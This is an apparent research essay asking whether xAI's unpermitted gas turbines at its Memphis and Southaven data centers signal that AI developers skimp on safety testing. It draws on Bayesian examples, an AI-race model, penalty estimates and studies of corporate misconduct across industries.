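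How much less depends on the competition. If customers switch as soon as a rival's model is better, a three-week delay can be expensive, and a company that releases several models a year faces the same temptation with each one. Safety tests also tend to come late, when the model is nearly finished and the launch date is close, whereas a company can apply for an air permit while it is still clearing the site.

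These differences make the carry-over argument a good deal weaker. They make it unlikely that developers, as a general rule, skimp on safety "at least as much" as they do on data centers, but a visible shortcut may still make a hidden one somewhat more likely.

### One founder's habits

The most visible shortcuts in this industry are xAI's, and regulators have faulted Musk's other companies for similar ones. A California air regulator cited Tesla in 2021 for installing and modifying paint shop equipment without a permit. Texas fined the Boring Company, his tunneling business, for discharging wastewater into the Colorado River without applying for permits. Neither company was in an AI race at the time. The turbines may therefore reveal how Musk runs companies but very little about AI developers in general.

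Musk also seems to build more than he needs. A PitchBook analyst quoted in Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) says he has a history of over-investing in infrastructure relative to demand, and xAI rented all of Colossus 1 to a competitor less than two years after rushing to finish it.

Even people who are angry at Anthropic disagree about how unusual Colossus is. The blog post *Claude prompts will soon directly poison lungs in South Memphis* argues that other gas-powered data centers will have proper emissions controls and calls Colossus "its own unique kind of bad". Joshi thinks most of the industry is bad. Both may be right, since the post is mainly about the air in nearby neighborhoods and Joshi is talking mainly about the climate. xAI's permit problems are unusual so far, though relying on gas is common in the industry.

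If the turbines do reflect Musk's habits, shortcuts are more likely to carry over at xAI, where he has the final say over both the models and the power plants, and less likely to carry over at other companies. Anthropic is a difficult case because it rents capacity at both Colossus sites and plans to burn a lot of gas, yet has a better reputation for safety than most of its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credited it with "a relatively strong (but I think still inadequate) safety culture". His praise carries some weight because he often criticizes the company, but it is one outsider's opinion.

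### Andy Masley's position

Andy Masley, a blogger in the effective altruism movement, spends much of his time correcting false claims about data centers, such as exaggerated figures for their water use. He is also very worried about advanced AI. Readers often ask him why he doesn't go along with the false claims, since anger at data centers might slow AI down. He answers that the backlash is probably neutral or somewhat bad for AI safety, though he says he isn't very confident.

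Masley doubts that the backlash can slow AI much. When one county rejects a data center, the developer usually finds another county. He cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban on new data centers in a single state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours. Developers train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as Masley knows, no local campaign has blocked one. The restrictions mainly affect data centers that run finished models for the public, so people would get slower and more expensive AI while the training he worries about continued.

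He also thinks voters might see a ban on data centers as the toughest possible position on AI, which would let politicians take credit for it and leave the models unregulated. Advanced training needs a few enormous sites, and he thinks this helps anyone trying to govern AI, because the sites' size and heat let outsiders find them. If public anger pushed companies to scatter their computers across smaller buildings, that advantage would shrink.

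Masley thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls might be good policy, but without one he sees mostly downsides.

Whether the backlash could help AI safety depends partly on what people are angry about. Masley points to a poll by the news outlet Heatmap in which very few people who explained their opposition in their own words mentioned anything like AI safety. By contrast, *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 75% of Americans oppose data centers being built locally and that data centers are now less popular than coal plants, and concludes that their physical effects can't be the main reason for the opposition.

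The post is probably right that many people have some deeper objection, but it needn't be about AI safety. They could dislike the companies or fear for their jobs.

Masley thinks most complaints about data centers are wrong, but he thinks complaints about Colossus, in Memphis, have more to them. When Anthropic took over the site, he wrote, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center". He disclosed in reply to a reader that someone on his organization's board works at Anthropic.

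Masley mainly asks whether the public's anger is useful, and he hardly discusses whether a company that pollutes is also careless with its models. Someone could agree with everything he writes about the backlash and still think that xAI's turbines are a bad sign about its safety tests.

### How much one shortcut should change an estimate

We can use probability theory to work out how bad a sign a visible shortcut is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 100 AI developers and half of them skimp on safety work that outsiders can't see. If 80% of the skimpers and 40% of the careful developers take visible shortcuts at their data centers, that makes 40 skimpers and 20 careful developers. A developer seen taking a visible shortcut then has a 40 in 60 chance of being a skimper, or 67%, up from 50%.

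Now suppose 70% of the careful developers take visible shortcuts too, because the whole industry is short of electricity. Still, 40 skimpers have visible shortcuts, but now 35 careful developers do as well. The chance that a developer with a visible shortcut is a skimper is 40 out of 75, or 53%, which is hardly more than before you looked.

The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is to multiply the starting odds by the ratio of the two percentages. A ratio of 80 to 40 doubles the odds, while a ratio of 80 to 70 barely changes them. The table adds two more invented cases and shows what to conclude about a developer that takes no shortcut. Each estimate starts at 50%.

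| Case | Skimpers who take the shortcut | Careful developers who take it | Chance of skimping if you see it | Chance of skimping if you don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly telling shortcut | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| Shortcut nearly everyone takes | 80% | 70% | 53% | 40% |
| Rare shortcut | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Skimpers who take care to look clean | 30% | 40% | 43% | 54% |

When nearly every developer takes a shortcut, a developer's refusal to take it is more informative than another's decision to take it. The last row represents the concern from the multitask model, in which a visible shortcut is a slightly good sign.

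Building a gas plant beside a data center is close to being a shortcut that nearly every developer takes. Better Data Center Project counts another 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid, due in large part to data centers, besides the on-site gas plants that developers are planning. It expects that by 2032, renewables will supply less than 20% of the energy from the on-site projects proposed so far. The fact that a developer burns gas is therefore very weak evidence that it is more careless than its rivals.

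Using xAI's data centers isn't especially rare either. Google has bought capacity from the company too, according to Willison.

Running dozens of turbines without a permit during a lawsuit over them looks more like the "rare" case. But it may look rare only because most of the on-site plants planned by the developer's rivals aren't running yet.

Memphis and Southaven also shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence, because the second set of turbines was largely the same decision again, as Mayo's remark about "copying and pasting" suggests. If each site doubled the odds, the estimate would rise from 50% to 67% and then to 80%, but Southaven should raise it by less than that. It still adds some evidence, because the company carried on after a year of complaints.

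A shortcut that every developer takes can still be evidence about the industry as a whole. If they all pollute because they are afraid of falling behind, the same fear could be leading them all to shorten safety tests. The starting figure of 50% would then be too low for every developer, even one with no turbines. But this holds only if competition caused the shortcuts, and many of them could have resulted from cheap gas or a founder's impatience instead.

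## Whether competition caused the shortcuts

Competition probably explains much of the hurry in Memphis and Southaven. It explains the missing permits less well, because companies with hardly any competitors have skipped the same kind of permit.

### A model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

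A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to its own risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

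s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

(If that is more than 1, every team is completely safe.) Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ set to 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
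| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, information can raise it too, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will drop precautions to stay in front. In the last column, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity e, so closer races are more dangerous.

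Extra teams can lower the risk, however, if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner will probably be a strong team that didn't need to gamble.

AI developers know a good deal about each other's progress because they publish test scores and analysts monitor their construction sites with satellite images. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, counted 119 cooling units in an image of the site and concluded that xAI had built in six months what took Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI 15 months. Satellite images help outsiders catch unpermitted turbines, but if the model is right, they also make the race more dangerous.

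The paper shows that competition could lead sensible teams to take terrible risks, but it contains no data, so it doesn't show that this has happened. Real developers also sell competing products side by side instead of racing to a single finish line.

### When the harm falls on neighbors

In the model, a careless winner ruins itself along with everyone else. That risk is the only thing that deters a team from cutting precautions, and it is the source of the 1/n in the equation. The exhaust in Southaven, by contrast, mostly harms people who have no stake in xAI. If the winner suffers none of the harm, a team gains by cutting precautions and loses nothing, so every team takes no precautions (s = 0), whether there are two teams or 20, and even if they hardly mind losing to each other. Permits, fines and lawsuits give a developer something to lose again, though less than the full harm.

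So the model predicts pollution even more readily than it predicts reckless AI, but this makes the turbines weaker evidence of a race. A company that can pass the harm on to its neighbors has a reason to pollute if it gains anything by starting early, and even a monopoly would gain if it were losing sales every day.

### What a day of electricity was worth

Thomas estimates that each megawatt can support $10 million to $12 million in revenue a year. At that rate, the 495 megawatts of turbines in Southaven at the end of 2025 could support $13.6 million to $16.3 million a day.

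Other estimates are higher. Modo Energy's *The $10-billion dollar case for on-site gas at data centers* gives a range of $9 million to $25 million per megawatt, based on companies' public disclosures. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the figure as high as $100 million for a developer that sells access to its own models at gross margins above 90%.

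We can check these numbers against Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month, which covers about 325,000 GPUs according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Roughly 220,000 of them are at Colossus 1, which uses about 300 megawatts. If the rest are newer chips at Colossus 2, they need about 190 megawatts, based on the ratio of chips to cooling that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues used. The rent would then be about $31 million per megawatt a year.

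| Basis | Per megawatt, per year | 495 megawatts, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | $10–12 million | $13.6–16.3 million |
| Modo Energy | $9–25 million | $12–34 million |
| Anthropic's rent | About $31 million | About $42 million |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Up to $100 million | Up to $136 million |

The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. It normally rises with inflation, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding left it without the price data, according to its *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. One violation would cost xAI less than 1% of the revenue in Thomas' estimate. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or 21% to 25% of that revenue.

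But xAI has to pay for chips, buildings, staff and gas out of its revenue, and if it kept less than about a fifth, a $3.4 million penalty would wipe out the gain. The turbines also didn't all run at once. On the other hand, no court has set a penalty, and it could be far below the maximum. When EPA decides what penalty to seek, it considers how serious the violation was, whether the company tried to comply, what it can pay and how much it gained by breaking the rule, according to EPA's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* (2025). A company would also allow for the chance of never paying a penalty, and xAI paid no court-imposed penalty for the temporary turbines at Colossus 1.

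A bigger problem with the calculation is that xAI wasn't earning this money when it made the decision. In September 2025, a month after the first turbines reached Southaven, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that xAI had yet to make "any meaningful external revenue". Most of its income seemed to come from X, Musk's social network. xAI was paying for speed in the hope of catching up. This fits a race better than an effort to avoid losing daily sales, although many startups spend ahead of their revenue without being in a race.

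Some people in and around the industry attribute the rush to potential revenue, and others to competition. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, told Scientific American that companies hurry because "every day that they're not online, they would be losing potential revenue". He didn't mention rivals. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought Musk would "do everything he can to not lose to Sam Altman", OpenAI's chief executive. In its complaint, the NAACP blames xAI's rush and quotes the company's boast that its construction was "outpacing every estimate". The lawsuit is unlikely to show why xAI was in a hurry, because the plaintiffs don't have to prove it.

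### What haste cost xAI

xAI's haste hurt the company as well as its neighbors. xAI had planned to train its best models on three data centers working together. When it connected Colossus 1 to the other two, more than 10 miles away, signals took too long to travel between them, and aging network equipment made the delay worse. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, says these problems, which Bloomberg first reported, are why SpaceX gave up on using the site for Grok.

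Colossus 1 also has three generations of chips: about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 of the much faster GB200s. During training, every chip has to finish a step before any can start the next, so the fast chips wait for the slow ones. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* attributes the mixture largely to how fast xAI built the data center, installing whatever chips it could get. It cites a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities, which said xAI was using only 11% of its chips' theoretical computing power. Meta and Google typically manage 40% or more. If the 11% is right, xAI was getting about as much computing from 220,000 chips as it would have from 60,000 running at 40%.

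According to Holbrook and colleagues, the chips at Colossus 1 made the load jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out a turbine's shaft, so xAI had to install 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth it out. They add that the burners in modern low-emission turbines work properly only above roughly half power. If the load swings below that, NOx rises sharply, so a plant whose turbines are badly matched to its load could also pollute more than regulators would expect from its permit application.

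Some of this would probably have happened even if xAI had built more slowly. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every year or two, so any data center that keeps growing will end up with a mixture. The distance between the sites also has nothing to do with how fast xAI built them. The mistake may even have been profitable, since Mirae estimated that Colossus 1 could earn $5 billion to $6 billion a year in rent, about as much as xAI was losing.

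However, Colossus 1 went badly as a way to win the AI race. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* quotes Musk as writing in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right first time around", though he was talking about the whole company. In September, The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reported that he had put a team of rocket engineers in charge of the data centers and that they were taking a very different approach.

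### Scarce electricity

A developer that has to wait as long as seven years for a grid connection has a reason to burn gas on site even if it has no rivals. In February 2026, Thomas argued that Google was building large data centers quickly without on-site gas, which suggested that developers didn't need it. By September, however, Holbrook and colleagues reported that Google, "historically the most reluctant", was going ahead with its off-grid turbines in Texas and also planned 900 megawatts of gas-powered fuel cells in Wyoming.

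Even the most reluctant developer gave in, which suggests that the shortage is real. But developers are causing much of it by all trying to buy power at once. By September 2026, they had placed firm orders for 75 gigawatts of on-site generation, about 20 of them in the second quarter. At least one buyer paid 16% above the contract price to take over someone else's place in the queue for a turbine. Scarcity and competition are therefore hard to separate as causes of the shortcuts.

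More competition can encourage AI developers to use cleaner electricity. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) models a developer choosing how capable to make its AI, where more capability takes more energy. The most important factor is whether customers' willingness to pay rises at least as fast as the energy needed. If it does, the developer keeps adding capability even when the extra electricity comes from fossil fuels. Adding a competitor cuts profit margins, so in a market of moderate size both developers give more weight to energy costs and have more reason to use renewables. In a very lucrative market, margins stay high enough that both can keep burning fossil fuels.

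With gross margins above 90%, AI looks like the second kind of market, so the size of the prize may matter more than the number of companies competing for it. But the model is about the choice between renewables and fossil fuels, and does not include the option of skipping permits.

### Lenient regulators

Mississippi's quick approval made the Southaven plant possible, but xAI had some say in which state it dealt with. After complaints about the turbines in Memphis, the city's chamber of commerce announced in May 2025 that Colossus 2 would have no turbines. xAI then bought the Southaven property, a former power plant just across the state line, where Shelby County had no authority over the air permit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues called this a "genius move".

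New Mexico shows how a stricter regulator can affect a developer in the same race. Before Project Jupiter switched to fuel cells, its developers had split the power supply into two plants, each just under the 250-ton threshold for a major source. One plant could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year, but the applicant asked for a cap of 248.9 tons. The state replied that it couldn't enforce a cap so close to the threshold. The applicant lowered both caps to 245 tons, received about 7,155 public comments, and then withdrew the plan. The fuel cells would emit about 37 tons in total, according to Holbrook and colleagues.

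Project Jupiter's backers were also in a hurry and tried to stay out of the major-source process, but they asked for permits and the state pushed back. Competition may determine how hard a developer looks for a shortcut, but the regulator strongly influences whether it finds one.

### Profit without a race

SpaceX now has a simpler reason to keep the turbines running, which is rental income. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that the company makes more than half its money by renting computing power to those two customers. Musk has warned engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offense. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Google pays $920 million a month, in addition to Anthropic's rent.

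Renting chips to a rival is odd behavior in the race that Armstrong and his coauthors described, because it makes the rival more capable. It makes sense only for a team that doesn't much mind losing or no longer expects to win. Earlier in 2026, Musk had called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". In May, after talking to its executives, he said "no one set off my evil detector", according to Tom's Hardware.

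The motive may therefore have changed between the first turbines and the last. xAI had little outside income and was trying to catch up with OpenAI when it brought in the first 27 in 2025. Most of the other 42 came after mid-April 2026, around the time it signed Anthropic as a tenant. The timing doesn't prove that the motive changed, because xAI must have arranged for at least some of the later turbines before the lease, and it also needed Colossus 2 to train Grok.

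Even if SpaceX is now more of a landlord than a competitor in AI, competition still affects Southaven because it lets SpaceX charge such high rent. Anthropic rented Colossus 1 because it was so short of computing power that it had been restricting how much its paying customers could use Claude. If it had kept doing so, some of them would probably have gone to a competitor.

### Musk's habits, and companies with no race to run

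Like Tesla and the Boring Company, SpaceX got into trouble over a missing permit before it had any part in the AI race. In 2024 Texas and the EPA penalized it for discharging water from its South Texas launch pad without the right permit, with the EPA penalty coming to about $148,000. SpaceX said regulators had told it that it could keep operating, and xAI later gave much the same defense in Mississippi. Since three of Musk's other companies had similar trouble, his management style looks like a large part of the explanation for xAI's shortcuts.

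Like Musk, Meta is in a hurry. Its first five buildings in New Albany took two to three years to build, while the five tents it started there between April and June 2026 are already standing, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*.

The best evidence that companies take such shortcuts even without competition comes from electric utilities. In 1999 the Justice Department sued seven utility companies on EPA's behalf for making major changes to old coal plants without the permits and pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires. EPA accused the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government-owned utility that supplies Memphis, of the same violations. Most of these utilities had a monopoly in their area, and none was racing to build anything. The utilities argued that the work was routine maintenance, which is exempt, much as xAI argued that its turbines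 were mobile.

The largest of those cases ended in 2007, when American Electric Power agreed to pay a $15 million penalty and install pollution controls worth $4.6 billion. Even without rivals, the utilities had a strong motive to avoid installing controls, because controls are expensive and the pollution harms people downwind. But the utilities wanted to save money, while xAI seems to have wanted to save time. Competition makes time more valuable, so it could still explain why xAI was willing to take a bigger legal risk than most companies would.

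### Competition and rule-breaking in other industries

Researchers can rarely watch companies break rules, but vehicle inspections let them come close. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), the management researchers Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel analyzed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Because the state restricts what garages can charge for a test, they can't compete much on price, but they can attract drivers by illegally passing cars that should fail.

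Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars on emissions tests at "considerably higher rates". They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which helps explain why they would cheat. As in Southaven, the people who breathe the extra exhaust, including NOx, have no say in the decision.

The researchers couldn't assign competitors to garages at random, and they inferred leniency from pass rates rather than observing cheating directly. Cars in neighborhoods with many garages might pass more often because they are better maintained, even after allowing for differences such as age.

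Snyder had stronger evidence on competition in an earlier study of liver transplants. Until March 2002, American patients moved up the waiting list for a liver if they were in intensive care, so a hospital could help its own patients by putting them there. When a reform removed that advantage, intensive care use fell most in areas with several transplant centers, which suggests that hospitals with local rivals had been gaming the list more. A rule change is a better test than a comparison between neighborhoods because it lets researchers compare each area with itself before the reform.

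Competition doesn't always have this effect. After the United States deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978, competition increased sharply, but the accident rate kept falling. An airline that has a crash loses the plane and many of its customers, and the government kept inspecting planes after it stopped setting fares. The garages had less to lose, since a driver whose dirty car passed had no reason to complain.

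As with the garages, outsiders bear much of the harm from AI data centers. But Anthropic and Google want computing power soon, and neither gains from a missing permit itself. AI models may be a closer match. Some customers want weaker precautions, such as when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request, and they can switch to a competitor's more permissive model. A careful developer could lose business, much as a garage can if it fails too many cars.

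## Whether misconduct in one area predicts misconduct in another

Companies with a record of breaking rules in one area are somewhat more likely to break them in another. Researchers have found this among thousands of American companies, though the link is weak and doesn't appear in every study. They don't seem to have tested it on AI developers, so whether it applies to a company like xAI or Anthropic depends largely on whether the reasons for the link elsewhere also exist there.

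### How strong the link is

In *Profiling*, the broadest study, Kedia, Luo and Rajgopal (2017) examined whether American public companies with bad compliance records were more likely to misreport their finances later. They scored each company relative to its industry on product safety, antitrust, treatment of workers and toxic emissions, and averaged the scores over five years to limit the effect of any one bad year. Then they looked for signs of misreporting between 1998 and 2011, such as corrected accounts, shareholder lawsuits and enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their sample had nearly 58,000 firm-years, each covering one company for one year.

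A company whose record was one standard deviation (a typical distance) worse than average was 25% more likely to face SEC enforcement. The SEC acted on misreporting in only 476 of the firm-years, or about 8 in every 1,000, so a 25% increase means about 10 in every 1,000. In any given year, almost all the companies with bad records had no SEC case.

The environmental score is the weakest part of the study but the most relevant to xAI's turbines. It measures a company's toxic emissions relative to its sales, because EPA's emissions data don't show which releases broke the law. A factory that pollutes within its permits can score as badly as one without a permit. The scores also don't account for how serious each violation was.

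Raghunandan (2021), in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment*, got a different result using data on 12,071 firm-years at large public companies between 2004 and 2015. The study covers wage theft, which is illegally underpaying workers, for instance by not paying them for overtime. Unlike most agencies, the Labor Department publishes the start and end dates of each wage violation, so Raghunandan could check what else a company was doing at the time.

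Overall, wage theft had no significant link with financial misconduct in the same year or the next. But companies were nearly 45% less likely to commit financial misconduct while their wage theft was undetected, and 7.5% more likely once they had been caught. Raghunandan's explanation is that a company secretly saving on wages has less need to manipulate its accounts, but after it gets caught, it needs another way to make its profits look good.

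About 4% of firm-years involved financial misconduct, so the 45% drop is only 1.8 percentage points and the 7.5% rise is 0.3 points. The 45% drop barely meets the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

The table puts both studies on the scale used earlier for turbines and safety tests. The last column shows how far a sign of the same strength would move someone who initially thought the chance of misconduct was 50%.

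| Known misconduct | Other misconduct | Change in likelihood | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance record one standard deviation worse than average | Corrected accounts | +12.5% | 53% |
| Same | Shareholder lawsuit | +11% | 53% |
| Same | SEC enforcement | +25% | 56% |
| Wage theft, not yet caught | Financial misconduct | −45% | 35% |
| Wage theft, caught | Financial misconduct | +7.5% | 52% |

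None of the increases comes close to the 67% in the invented example of a fairly telling shortcut. But one standard deviation isn't extreme. Running dozens of turbines without permits during a lawsuit is probably a much bigger departure from what other developers do, so it might justify a bigger change of opinion.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kedia and colleagues compared companies with each other, while Raghunandan compared each company with itself in other years. If a company is careless every year, the first method detects that, but the second cancels it out. Judging whether xAI is more careless than Google therefore requires the first kind of study. The second kind is more useful for predicting whether xAI would test its models differently if a court made it switch off the turbines.

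Other work is also mixed. Raghunandan's earlier analysis, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Are Non-Financial and Financial Misconduct Related?* (2019), found that companies did commit wage theft and financial misconduct at the same time. *Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* concludes that non-financial misconduct may predict accounting problems in the same year and in later years. It also raises the possibility that companies shift to whatever kind of misconduct the government polices least, which for an AI developer in 2026 could easily be misconduct in safety testing.

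### Pollution and worker safety at the same plant

Research on pollution and workplace safety is closer to the events in Southaven. *When and Why do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) studied 116 American pulp and paper mills from 1979 to 1990. Mills that violated water pollution or workplace safety rules were more likely to violate air pollution rules.

This carry-over seems to come mostly from the mill rather than its owner. Older mills, bigger mills and those that made their own pulp complied with air rules less often, while the owning company's size and profits generally made no significant difference. Some old pulp mills stood directly over a river so that spills could drain through holes in the floor. Such a building will have trouble meeting several sets of rules, whoever owns it. The researchers accounted for each mill's age, size and type, but they couldn't measure everything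 that makes a mill hard to run cleanly.

In later results from an EPA grant report, plants with water violations again complied less with air rules, and the plant again mattered more than the company, though the researchers called these findings preliminary. Elizabeth Grossman, writing for the public health blog The Pump Handle, found that many plants that chronically violated the Clean Air Act had also been cited for exposing workers to dangerous chemicals. She didn't compare them with cleaner plants, so her article can't show how unusual this was.

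If bad equipment and bad local managers cause most of the overlap, we can learn little from it about AI models, because a turbine yard in Mississippi and a research team in California share neither. It would be more reasonable to predict that xAI also neglects worker safety or noise in Southaven. The company may still matter, though. Gray and Shadbegian cite an earlier study that found steel mills with the same owner tended to have similar compliance records.

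### Shared leadership or culture

One reason misconduct carries over from one area to another is that the same person, or the same attitude, is behind both. Davidson, Dey and Smith (2015), in *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk*, tested this by checking executives' legal records outside work. Chief executives and finance chiefs with a record were more likely to commit fraud at work. According to Kedia and colleagues, the study included 109 chief executives, and the records included both serious crimes and traffic violations.

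The sample is small, and the researchers could count only frauds that were discovered. But the study is one of the cleaner tests of character, because a speeding ticket has nothing to do with a company's old machinery or quarterly profits. The researchers also found that executives who owned luxury goods didn't commit more fraud. Chief executives with expensive tastes did run companies with looser financial controls, however, so a leader can apparently make misconduct easier for other people without taking part in it.

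Kedia and colleagues followed chief executives who moved between companies. The executive made a difference to misreporting, but the company's past record still predicted it after they accounted for the executive. They think a company's culture can survive a change of leader. They have in mind a culture where managers care more about whether a job gets done than about how, and employees learn this without anyone telling them to break a rule.

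The explanation based on culture and leadership fits xAI best. Musk controls the data centers and the models, and several of his other companies have had permit trouble. Because he also founded xAI, it had no earlier culture that might have restrained him. The explanation fits Microsoft's New Jersey project poorly, because the people seeking the air permit worked for Nebius.

Bad habits can also respond to incentives. During the period Raghunandan studied, federal appeals courts disagreed about when executives were personally liable for wage theft. Where rulings made executives less liable, the share of firm-years with wage theft rose by about 4 percentage points, compared with a sample average of about 9%. Where rulings made them more liable, it fell by about 2 points, although that result was weaker. So even careless executives may take more care when they face personal penalties. Few laws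 make executives personally liable for skipping a safety test on an AI model.

### Companies that behave worse after doing good

Good conduct can also predict misconduct. Ormiston and Wong (2013) predicted that companies would treat people worse after a period of social responsibility because their leaders would feel they had earned moral credit, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. They found this pattern, and it was stronger at companies whose chief executives tried to project a moral image, according to Sean Nealon of the University of California.

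On this theory, Anthropic is the obvious company to worry about, because it presents itself as the responsible AI developer. Its reputation for safety might make its leaders more comfortable about burning gas or renting Colossus. Paying for some grid upgrades might equally make them feel entitled to skip a safety test.

But the theory is easy to misuse, because if good and bad behavior both count as evidence of hidden carelessness, no developer can ever look careful. The finding also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that a company with more staff, products and publicity has more chances to do both good and harm. And it conflicts with what Kedia and colleagues found, which was that past violations were followed by more misconduct, not less. Both effects could exist at different companies, but then neither would reliably predict what any one company will do.

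### Shared financial pressure

A company may also take shortcuts in several areas at once because of a single shortage, usually of money or time. The best evidence comes from workplace injuries, which tend to rise when a company takes less care and which outsiders often don't notice.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at American workplaces with their owners' quarterly results. Investors punish companies that miss analysts' profit forecasts, so managers sometimes strain to meet them. Companies that only just met their forecasts had more injuries than those that missed them or beat them comfortably. The difference was roughly 12% according to OHS Insider's *New Study Says Managers May Compromise Safety Due to Earnings Expectations*, and 10% to 15% according to Ozel in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study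 says* (2017).

Injuries were lower at companies that missed the forecast, which suggests that managers cut back on care mainly when a target is within reach. The companies that just made it had increased workloads and cut nonessential spending. The study can't prove that the target caused the injuries, since an unusually busy quarter could lead to both more accidents and slightly better profits. But Raghunandan found something similar with wage theft, which was 13.7% more likely when a company met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share. The same pressure therefore seems to affect both injuries and wage theft, which otherwise have little in common.

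Lack of money has a similar effect. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rose when companies had more debt or suddenly lost cash, and fell when they unexpectedly gained some. The injury data came from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual survey, according to Carrier Management (2016). An earlier draft, *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2013), compared the same workplaces over time, which rules out the possibility that indebted companies simply own more dangerous factories. It doesn't rule out a common cause, such as bad management, that both leaves a company short of cash and makes its workplaces less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety also got worse when companies broke the terms of their loans and their lenders pressed them to cut costs.

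Most of these injuries could have happened without anyone breaking the law. Raghunandan gives the example of a company that services a machine six times a year when the law requires four. The company can legally cut back to four, even though someone may get hurt as a result, and it commits a violation only if it goes below that. The injury studies are therefore more useful than the fraud studies for thinking about AI safety, because AI developers can also drop many precautions without breaking any law.

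Studies disagree about whether financial trouble leads companies to break rules. *Exploring the Relationship Between Profit-Squeeze and Occupational Safety and Health Violations* looked at 77 companies from 1993 to 2000 and found only mixed support for the idea that struggling companies break more safety rules. In Kedia and colleagues' much bigger sample, the violators were more profitable than companies with clean records.

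Leading AI developers seem able to afford safety equipment. Even xAI, which was losing billions of dollars a year, found the money for two enormous data centers. Earnings targets are more relevant, since Google, Microsoft and Meta have faced them for years.

Mining is a closer parallel, because miners hurry most when business is good. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how safety at American metal mines changed with world metal prices. A single mine has little influence over the world price of copper, so changes in the price are almost as good as an experiment. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations rose substantially. An hour spent on precautions costs a mine more when its metal is worth more. But injuries fell when a mine's income rose without its metal becoming more valuable.

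AI developers have plenty of cash, but their time is also very valuable. In the mines, the value of time usually mattered more than having cash. If AI developers behave the same way, their wealth won't protect anyone while demand for computing stays this high.

However, this sort of pressure doesn't help much in distinguishing one developer from another. A high copper price affects every copper mine, and a shortage of computing power affects every AI developer. If pressure is the main cause, xAI's rivals may be skipping just as many tests.

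### Uneven detection

Uneven inspection can also make two kinds of misconduct look linked when they aren't. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 20% chance of breaking an air rule and an independent 20% chance of breaking a safety rule. Inspectors watch 500 of the companies closely and catch 80% of their violations, but they catch only 20% at the other 500.

The inspectors will catch 100 companies breaking the air rule, and 80 of those will be companies they watch closely. They will also catch about 14 of the 100 breaking the safety rule, compared with 10 in every 100 companies overall. Companies that break the air rule will seem more than a third more likely to break the safety rule, even though they aren't. This false link is bigger than any of the real increases in the table.

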